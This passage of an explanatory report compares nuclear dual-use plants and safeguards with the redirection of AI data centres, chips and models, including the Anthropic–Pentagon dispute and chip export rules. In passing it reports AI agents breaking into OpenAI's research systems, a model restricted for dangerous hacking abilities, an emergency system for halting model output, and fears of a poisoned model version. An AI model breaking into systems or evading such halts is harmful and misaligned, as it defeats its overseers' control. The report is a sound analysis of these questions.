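| 100 kg | 1 kg | 0.1 |
| 1,300 kg | 13 kg | 1.6 |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |

The middle row matches Milhollin's example, the 1,300 kilograms of plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel. He took 1 per cent as the theoretical limit of accuracy for a reprocessing plant and said the error could reach 10 per cent in practice, or 130 kilograms for Tarapur's plutonium.

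A statistical test gives a rough limit on plant size. Inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, need a standard error of no more than 8 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. If the standard error is 1 per cent of the plutonium measured, one material balance can cover only about 240 kilograms. Using 4 kilograms as the significant quantity, instead of 8, would halve that limit.

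Measuring in more batches reduces only some errors. If workers measured the 1,300 kilograms in 100 equal batches, and the errors were random and independent, most would cancel out, leaving a total error of about 1.3 kilograms. But a miscalibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, so its errors would add up to 13 kilograms.

Checking the material accounts more often also helps, mainly against a sudden theft. In a monthly balance at the same plant, the error would be about 1.1 kilograms, so a loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. But an operator who removed 0.7 kilograms every month would stay within each month's error and have 8.4 kilograms after a year. Canada's nuclear regulator had a similar concern in 1972. It thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Cameras, seals and equipment checks are partly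 meant to detect removals that wouldn't show up in the accounts.

### Detection and prevention

IAEA inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own material, but they can report a diversion, and the risk of discovery may deter one. Milhollin distinguishes detecting a diversion from warning other countries in time to act. After inspectors notice a discrepancy, the agency has to evaluate it, report it to the director general and bring it before the board. He cites an estimate that these steps would take six months, whereas a prepared country could turn plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks. The agency might act faster in an obvious case, but it would still depend on governments to respond.

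Changing a reactor's design can reduce the amount of plutonium it produces. Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak, like CIRUS, was designed to use natural uranium and heavy water and to produce 40 megawatts. In a July 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to rebuild Arak to produce no more than 20 megawatts, using uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Halving the power would roughly halve the plutonium. Enriched fuel would reduce it further, because uranium-238 would capture fewer of the neutrons. Iran also promised to send the used fuel abroad and not to reprocess any for 15 years.

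A drawback of the new design was that it needed enriched fuel, and enrichment plants can also make material for bombs. The agreement addressed this by separately limiting Iran's enrichment. Iran removed the original reactor vessel and filled its openings with concrete in January 2016. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and the rebuilt reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed the site in June 2025. Iran could break its promise about used fuel at any time, but it would have needed another reactor vessel to return to the original design.

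## AI data centres that change purpose

Rebuilding the Arak reactor to make less plutonium required a new reactor vessel. The operator of an AI data centre can change what its chips do by loading different software, and some companies do this every day. Redirection takes months or years if it also requires changes to the data centre's land, grid connection, buildings or cooling equipment.

### A data centre on the site of an enrichment plant

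From the 1950s until 2013, a government-owned plant at Paducah, Kentucky, enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and power stations. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that private companies would build an AI data centre there. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and run the data centre, and NextEra Energy will build and own its power supply. Two local cooperatives will provide electricity service.

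The data centre is to have a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation, slightly more than the data centre needs, and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The companies expect to spend more than $100 billion of private money and to finish construction in 2031. When the department announced the project, Kentucky's utility regulator had not yet approved the power contract.

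For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts.

The developers will reuse very little of the old plant. It enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which pumps repeatedly forced uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules containing uranium-235 passed through slightly faster. Centrifuges, which use far less electricity, have made this process obsolete. Workers still have to dismantle the machinery, demolish the buildings and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. The department expects the clean-up to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). If both schedules hold, the data centre will open 34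 years before the clean-up ends.

The site still has open land, a water supply, fibre-optic cable and high-capacity transmission lines, which the U.S. Department of Energy lists as its attractions. Enriching uranium and running AI chips have little in common except that both use a great deal of electricity. Paducah is therefore a good example of reusing a site, but not of converting a nuclear plant to a new purpose. Chips and servers usually account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, so the companies would probably have to spend most of the $100 billion wherever they built it.

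The department also announced a data centre at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio in March 2026, and in July it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for one at Savannah River, ABC News reported. A commercial data centre at Savannah River would share the site with active weapons work. The site's five production reactors have closed, but workers there still extract the tritium made at Watts Bar.

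### From games to neural networks

The best-known redirection of computing hardware is the use of video-game graphics processors for AI. Nvidia, now the largest maker of AI chips, first sold these processors to gamers. In 2007 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other kinds of calculation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used two ordinary gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, in five to six days. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to adopt both neural networks and graphics processors.

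No one had to alter the cards, but Nvidia had already done part of the conversion by making their processors programmable. In this respect the cards resembled the reactors whose designers planned for a second product. Memory limited the researchers more than speed did. Each card had only three gigabytes, so they had to split AlexNet across two.

Researchers still use gaming cards. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 6,557 mentions of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, in research papers, up 9 per cent in a year. Nvidia's much more powerful Blackwell data-centre chips had 902. These counts show what academics can afford rather than where most AI computing happens. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to other cards, which makes it a poor choice for training a large model.

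Nvidia has also restricted this use by contract. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its gaming-card software to forbid most use in data centres, for which it sells more expensive chips, but it made an exception for cryptocurrency mining.

### What cryptocurrency miners could convert

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by using computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. What they can reuse for AI depends on which currency they mined.

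Graphics cards were well suited to mining Ethereum. When Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, the cards' owners had to find other uses for them, and some rented them out for AI. CoreWeave, founded in 2017 to mine Ethereum, had begun to change its business earlier by renting out its graphics cards. It then borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia's data-centre chips. By 2026 it was one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute, and that year it began supplying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Epoch AI. The company's experience of running large numbers of chips probably helped more than the original mining cards, which contributed little.

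Bitcoin miners use chips whose circuits are built to perform one calculation, a function called SHA-256. These chips can't do the multiplications a neural network needs, and no software can change that. A Bitcoin company that moves into AI has to sell or scrap its machines, or keep mining with them somewhere else.

A Bitcoin mine converted to AI can keep its grid connection. A new connection for a large site can take years to obtain, so AI companies will pay a great deal for a site that already has one. Much of the rest needs replacing. A typical mine is a shed cooled by fans, but the newest AI chips need liquid cooling. Its owner can also switch it off whenever electricity is expensive, whereas AI customers expect continuous service.

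Several Bitcoin companies announced conversions in 2025:

- TeraWulf agreed in August to lease more than 200 megawatts at its Lake Mariner site in New York State to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, with Google guaranteeing part of the payments. Lake Mariner had been a coal-fired power station before it was a Bitcoin mine.
- IREN agreed in November to provide Microsoft with $9.7 billion of AI computing over five years from its site at Childress, Texas. It ordered $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment from Dell to do so, or about 60 per cent of the value of the contract.
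- Bitfarms said in November that it would give up Bitcoin mining over the next two years. It planned to start with an 18-megawatt site in Washington State, under a $128 million contract for equipment and building materials, and to finish there in December 2026.

Conversions can also run late. Core Scientific, another Bitcoin miner, began converting much of its capacity for CoreWeave in 2024. CoreWeave offered to buy the company for about $9 billion in July 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer in October. In November CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a data-centre developer had fallen behind schedule. Press reports identified the developer as Core Scientific.

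Finished AI data centres can change users more easily, because a new customer, even a competitor, can use the same chips. In 2026 Anthropic began renting compute from SpaceX, whose AI division develops competing models, according to Epoch AI.

### Supercomputers at the weapons laboratories

The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons also use their computers for AI. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, went into service in early 2025. Its main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. Before the laboratory moved it to classified work, researchers from the laboratory, the chipmaker AMD and Columbia University used it to predict protein structures with AI.

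Weapons simulations usually need numbers accurate to about 16 digits, which a computer stores in 64 bits. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, often stored in only 8 bits. El Capitan's 44,544 AMD chips can process both, and in theory each performs about 16 times as many 8-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones. A machine built for physics can therefore be a powerful AI computer without new hardware.

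El Capitan is one of the world's fastest scientific computers, but it is small by the standards of AI companies. Analysts often measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90 per cent range 1.25 to 2.19 million), about 40 times as many. A government that wanted much more AI computing quickly would have to use commercial data centres.

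Los Alamos designed another machine, Venado, for both simulation and AI from the start. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. The chips and the model's weights stayed the same, but the move changed who could use them and for what.

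### Switching between training and inference

An operator can switch a working cluster to a different job without any construction. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume, so the operator can stop a run and lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. Scheduling software then assigns the chips to a new job, and they load a different program and different weights. If the new job is inference, the operator also has to direct customers' requests to those chips.

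The two jobs use memory differently. For each weight, a common method of training stores about 16 bytes: the weight itself, the latest calculation of how to change it, a more precise copy, and two running averages of past changes. Inference can manage with two bytes or fewer. For a model with 100 billion weights and H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, this means:

| Job | Memory for the model | H100s needed to hold it |
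|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,600 gigabytes | 20 |
| Inference | 200 gigabytes | 3 |

Training and running a model both need extra memory for work in progress, and a training run uses far more chips than its memory needs require, to finish sooner. A group of chips that can train a model always has enough memory to run it, but a group that can run a model often has too little memory to train it.

Loading 200 gigabytes of weights over a single 400-gigabit-per-second network link, a common speed in AI clusters, takes four seconds. Starting the software and checking the chips typically takes minutes.

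Networking can be a harder obstacle to overcome. Inference can run on small groups of chips, but the links within each group must be very fast. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on an online forum, argues that the memory in each group limits the size of model that a company can serve efficiently. By his figures, a group in Nvidia's older systems has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, while one in its newer GB200 and GB300 systems has 14 to 20. A model with three trillion weights at one byte each would take up three terabytes. It would fit easily into one newer group, but an operator using older ones would have to spread it over several and accept slower connections between them.

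Newer chips have improved faster at inference than their raw speed suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. An estimate of what a cluster could do in a new role may therefore be far off if it is based only on operation counts.

Some chips suit only inference. The start-up Groq built one that keeps model weights in 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. This makes responses fast, but a 200-gigabyte model would need about 870 of these chips, and they are impractical for training large models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders in December 2025, a deal that Air Street Press describes as an acquisition. Chips that suit only training are rarer, because the memory and fast links that training needs are also useful for inference.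 Nesov thinks Amazon's Trainium chip, despite its name, is probably among those that run some of the largest commercial models for customers.

The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear. Around September 2024, AI companies began getting much more out of post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text practises on scored tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a company reach the same performance with about a tenth as much compute in the earlier stage. The model has to produce answers to be scored, and producing answers is inference, so a cluster can spend much of a training run doing the same work it would do for customers.

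### Who uses the chips, and for what

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference. It based the estimate on press reports of documents shown to investors. The split is approximate, partly because Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

The training runs that produced finished models probably took up a minority of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive models of that period, used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones give about $1.2 billion. Much of the rest must have gone on experiments, such as testing methods on small models before using them on a large one. An outsider who watched only for large training runs would miss this work.

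According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and most of that also went to research and training. Both companies could in principle shift a large share of their chips to serving customers' requests, or to some other task, without buying more.

AI developers can't necessarily switch all their compute to research. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to these developers' models directly, using computers in their own data centres. Epoch AI warns that a developer may not control those computers and may be unable to use them for research. It estimates that these services used about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

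Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total and divided it among advanced AI, cloud customers and internal work such as choosing which advertisements to show. A large part of the world's AI hardware is therefore used for purposes other than advanced AI, and its owners could redirect it to advanced AI if that became more profitable or a government required it.

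### A month's work for 100,000 chips

The cost of redirecting a cluster is mostly the work that it would otherwise have done. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. If they do useful work 40 per cent of the time, in a day they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that some AI laws use as a threshold, would take

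10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 29 days.

At $2 per chip per hour, renting the cluster for that long would cost about $140 million. If the company kept half the chips for customers, the run would take 58 days, assuming the remaining chips were equally efficient.

The same cluster could instead run a trained model. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. Chips producing text often wait for data from memory, so suppose that they do useful work only 10 per cent of the time. The cluster would then produce 50 million tokens a second, or about 125 trillion over the 29 days. The company gives up that output if it uses the cluster for training. Unlike Calder Hall's fuel, the chips can do either job afterwards.

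Clusters of this size exist. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 GB200s could complete the example run in under 12 days at the same utilisation.

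### How quickly the work changes

In March 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it used more of its servers to answer customers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. Over the 24 hours for which it gave figures, it ran its models on an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, with a peak of 278.

OpenAI routinely uses automated systems to move capacity between the models it offers to customers, and the danger is moving too much at once. These systems once caused an outage that disrupted service for about 30 minutes. A protective mechanism had paused some of the changes, but the software kept queuing new ones based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all took effect together and took many of the programs serving customers offline.

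OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best evidence on how a company reassigns chips when it restricts one use of them. On 7 August 2026 the company found early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed (training in which models practise on scored tasks). The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

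These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in this work, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The figures cover one kind of training at one company for one week, and they can't prove that the restriction caused the whole shift. But they are consistent with OpenAI's account of researchers finding other uses for the chips. A rule against one use of a cluster may do little to reduce total AI development.

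On 20 July, after AI agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with new limits. This broader restriction sharply reduced reinforcement learning while teams rearranged their work. OpenAI still had the chips but couldn't use them for this kind of training without the service.

Stopping a job is faster than replacing it with another. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers inference in research, including the answers that models generate during training, and is designed to stop all such output if it fails. Operators can also stop the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds, by inserting the control rods. Chips are free for another job as soon as they stop, but operators have to keep cooling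 a reactor's fuel after shutdown and can't use the reactor for anything else in the meantime.

The table compares changes of use at reactors and in computing. The times for Paducah and Bitfarms are the owners' plans.

| Change | What it required | Time |
|---|---|---|
| N Reactor, from plutonium alone to plutonium and electricity | A generating plant | About 3½ years from approval to first power |
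| CIRUS, from research to a nuclear device | Building the device, with plutonium already available | About 2 years |
| Calder Hall, from electricity to weapon-grade plutonium | Fresh fuel, removed early | Up to a year, then about 100 days of cooling |
| Paducah, from enrichment to AI | A new data centre and power station | About 5 years from announcement to completion |
| Bitfarms' Washington site, from Bitcoin to AI | New chips and liquid cooling | About 13 months |
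| OpenAI's chips, from Astra to other models | New assignments and software | Within a week |
| DeepSeek's servers, from inference to training | New assignments and software | Within a day |

Computing's advantage over nuclear power comes from chips that are already installed and can do the new job. There is little or no advantage when someone has to build a plant or replace its equipment.

Even then, an operator can have useful output within minutes only if the cluster switches to a model that already exists. If the new purpose needs a new model, the switch also takes the 29 days of the example run, plus time for the experiments before it and the testing afterwards. A company or government in a hurry would therefore try to adapt an existing model before training a new one.

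## Commercial AI models in military service

The American military buys access to AI models that companies first built for the public and has adapted them for its own use. Its agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed what the military could do with Claude, and the resulting court papers describe in unusual detail how a civilian model came to be used for military work.

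### How the Pentagon obtained Claude

The fullest account of commercial AI models in military service is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputed most of the facts in it. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors and takes no part in running it. In November 2024, for example, the software contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would offer Anthropic's model Claude on a system cleared for secret data. Amazon keeps its data centres for classified work separate from its commercial ones and disconnected from the public internet.

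The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling at about the same time.

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values and intentions, running software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. It built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, and the Pentagon has used them since March 2025. The monitoring software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection,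 but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial Claude model in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Moving Claude into government work therefore required changes to the model and its terms, but not to the chips.

Anthropic could not enforce the two prohibitions because they existed only in the contract and the company could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. Canada was in a similar position with India's CIRUS reactor. Anthropic also could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Its main leverage was over the next version, since an upgrade to Claude is a new model that replaces the old one. A reactor eventually stops without fresh fuel, whereas an old model keeps working but falls behind newer ones.

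### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract.

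Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier. Amodei refused on 26 February.

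The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

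According to the district court, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered on 5 March that Anthropic's products be removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, by 1 September. The removal took a little longer. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to move by October.

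An operator can load a different model onto its chips in minutes, but the Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude. It probably took this long because the Pentagon had to test and approve the substitutes, and because contractors had built Claude into their own products. An organisation that relies on a model may therefore take much longer to replace it than the hardware requires.

### Two courts and two laws

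Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

| Measure | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | San Francisco court blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Same court ruled it unlawful |
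| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Same court overturned it on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Washington appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the first three measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin also noted that Michael wrote the risk assessment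 while negotiating with the company, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to a different under secretary. She ruled for the government on one claim because she thought Anthropic had not proved that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, saying that judges should hesitate to manage military procurement during an active conflict. In September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the Secretary responsible for weighing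 the risks of new technology.

Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution, and the appeals court found that it had not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

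For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for anything else.

### Company limits and government discretion

Anthropic's first argument was that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told the Pentagon this and said that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

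Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that no one has time to read, but a model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person. If so, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it once did. Anthropic also said it was not trying to run the military. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

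The argument for government discretion starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the Pentagon, but no one elected Anthropic's executives. If existing law permits too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every supplier. A company that can prohibit two uses could also prohibit more, and a commander using several models would have to know what each supplier allowed.

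Restrictions can also be hard to apply during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The government also worried about future versions of Claude. The Pentagon tests each one but can miss a hidden flaw in a system that is so hard to inspect. The government conceded that other companies' models are equally opaque, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust.

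Much of this disagreement matters less if the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That argument is a strong objection to Hegseth's ban on unrelated business but a weaker one to removing Claude from contractors' military work, because the Pentagon could stop buying Claude directly and still receive it inside other companies' products.

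Changing supplier is also harder if one company has a model that no other can match. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company on it. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk.

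### Buying, contracting and compelling

The simplest way for a government to redirect private computing is to pay for it. It can rent chips or buy access to a model and, as a large customer, demand terms such as "any lawful use". The company can refuse and lose the business. The government can also download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own computers, subject to any licence conditions.

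The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the president go further. Congress has to renew most of its powers periodically. They include two that could apply to AI:

- The president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.
- The president can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market requires a further finding that it is scarce and essential to defence.

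The priority power fits rented computing fairly well. If a cloud company already rents out the kind of chips the Pentagon wants, an order could require it to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. The company would still own the chips and be paid for their use.

It is much less clear that the act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its two prohibitions. Under the government's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that an unrestricted Claude is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that the model would be the same with or without the prohibitions, and that Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the Pentagon, which makes them look negotiable.

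The government's case would be weaker if Anthropic's training caused the model to refuse a task. Anthropic would then have to train a different version, because deleting a contract clause would not stop the refusal. Ordering a company to make something new is a larger demand than ordering it to sell what it already has, and Anthropic could also claim that the order interfered with its freedom of speech. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so the dispute produced no ruling on these questions.

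The act does not currently let the president take a data centre or model weights outright. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

### When the state owned the plants

The American government owned the country's plutonium, so it did not need such powers over it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all fissile material in the country the property of the new Atomic Energy Commission and provided compensation for any previous owner. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce such material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Its commissioners were civilians, and the armed forces received material or weapons only when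 the president directed the Commission to deliver them.

The government owned the plants and hired private companies to run them, so it kept Hanford's reactors when General Electric took over from Du Pont. But Anthropic owns Claude, so after its dispute with the company, the Pentagon had to change models as well as suppliers.

The government owned the reactors, but officials still disagreed about what they were for, as the long dispute over N Reactor's steam showed. No company could veto the outcome. A contract for computing could copy the Commission's right to take N Reactor back to make plutonium. Under such a contract, the government would pay a data centre's owner to serve ordinary customers until the military needed the chips.

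The US government gradually gave up its nuclear monopoly. Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence from 1954, and nuclear fuel from 1964. AI developed in the opposite order, with private companies owning the chips and models before the military wanted them. A president would need a new law, and probably a great deal of money for compensation, to gain the powers over AI that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government over nuclear technology.

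### Two customers for one model

A dual-purpose reactor and a commercial AI model can each serve military and civilian customers. But at Calder Hall, operators who removed fuel early to get weapon-grade plutonium needed much more fuel to generate the same amount of electricity. With an AI model, both customers can use copies without making it worse for either, and they compete only for computing time.

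How much computing time the military needs depends on how it uses the model. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could produce 50 million tokens a second, or about 4.3 trillion a day. If the Pentagon's roughly three million staff each used 20,000 tokens a day, enough for a few long conversations, they would need 60 billion, or 1.4 per cent of the cluster's output, which civilian customers would hardly notice. If instead a tenth of them each ran an AI agent that used 10 million tokens a day, they would need 3 trillion, or about 70 per cent, leaving less than a third of the cluster for civilian customers.

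Classified work makes it harder for military and civilian users to share hardware. Claude Gov is a separate model from the public one, and chips on a classified network cannot serve the public when they are idle, so the owner has to divide the hardware in advance. The owner may also have to wipe or replace equipment before returning it to civilian use.

The separation also makes it easier to end one use without ending the other. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its classified systems while Anthropic continued to serve its civilian customers.

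## AI chips sold abroad

An American AI chip sold to a foreign buyer is the closest modern counterpart to CIRUS, the research reactor that Canada supplied to India. In both cases the supplier hands over a machine that can be used for military work without modification, then relies on the buyer's promises and whatever checks the buyer accepts. American rules on chip exports are much stricter than the terms India received in 1956, but an approved buyer can still pass chips to someone else, and a company in one country can rent chips in another without possessing them.

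### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

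1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. They also cover some weaker chips with high performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to get the same result.

US export rules cover chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, because manufacturers use American technology to make nearly all advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for controlled American goods and often cannot get one.

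*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dates the first controls to 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that were both fast and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year after the first controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed as a criterion, which ended those sales. In 2024, BIS began approving some foreign data centres in advance if they met security conditions (*Export License Exception Expanded*).

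In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip designed for China, but it allowed them again in July.

### Sales to China and the Gulf

Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The chip figures below come from manufacturers' specifications.

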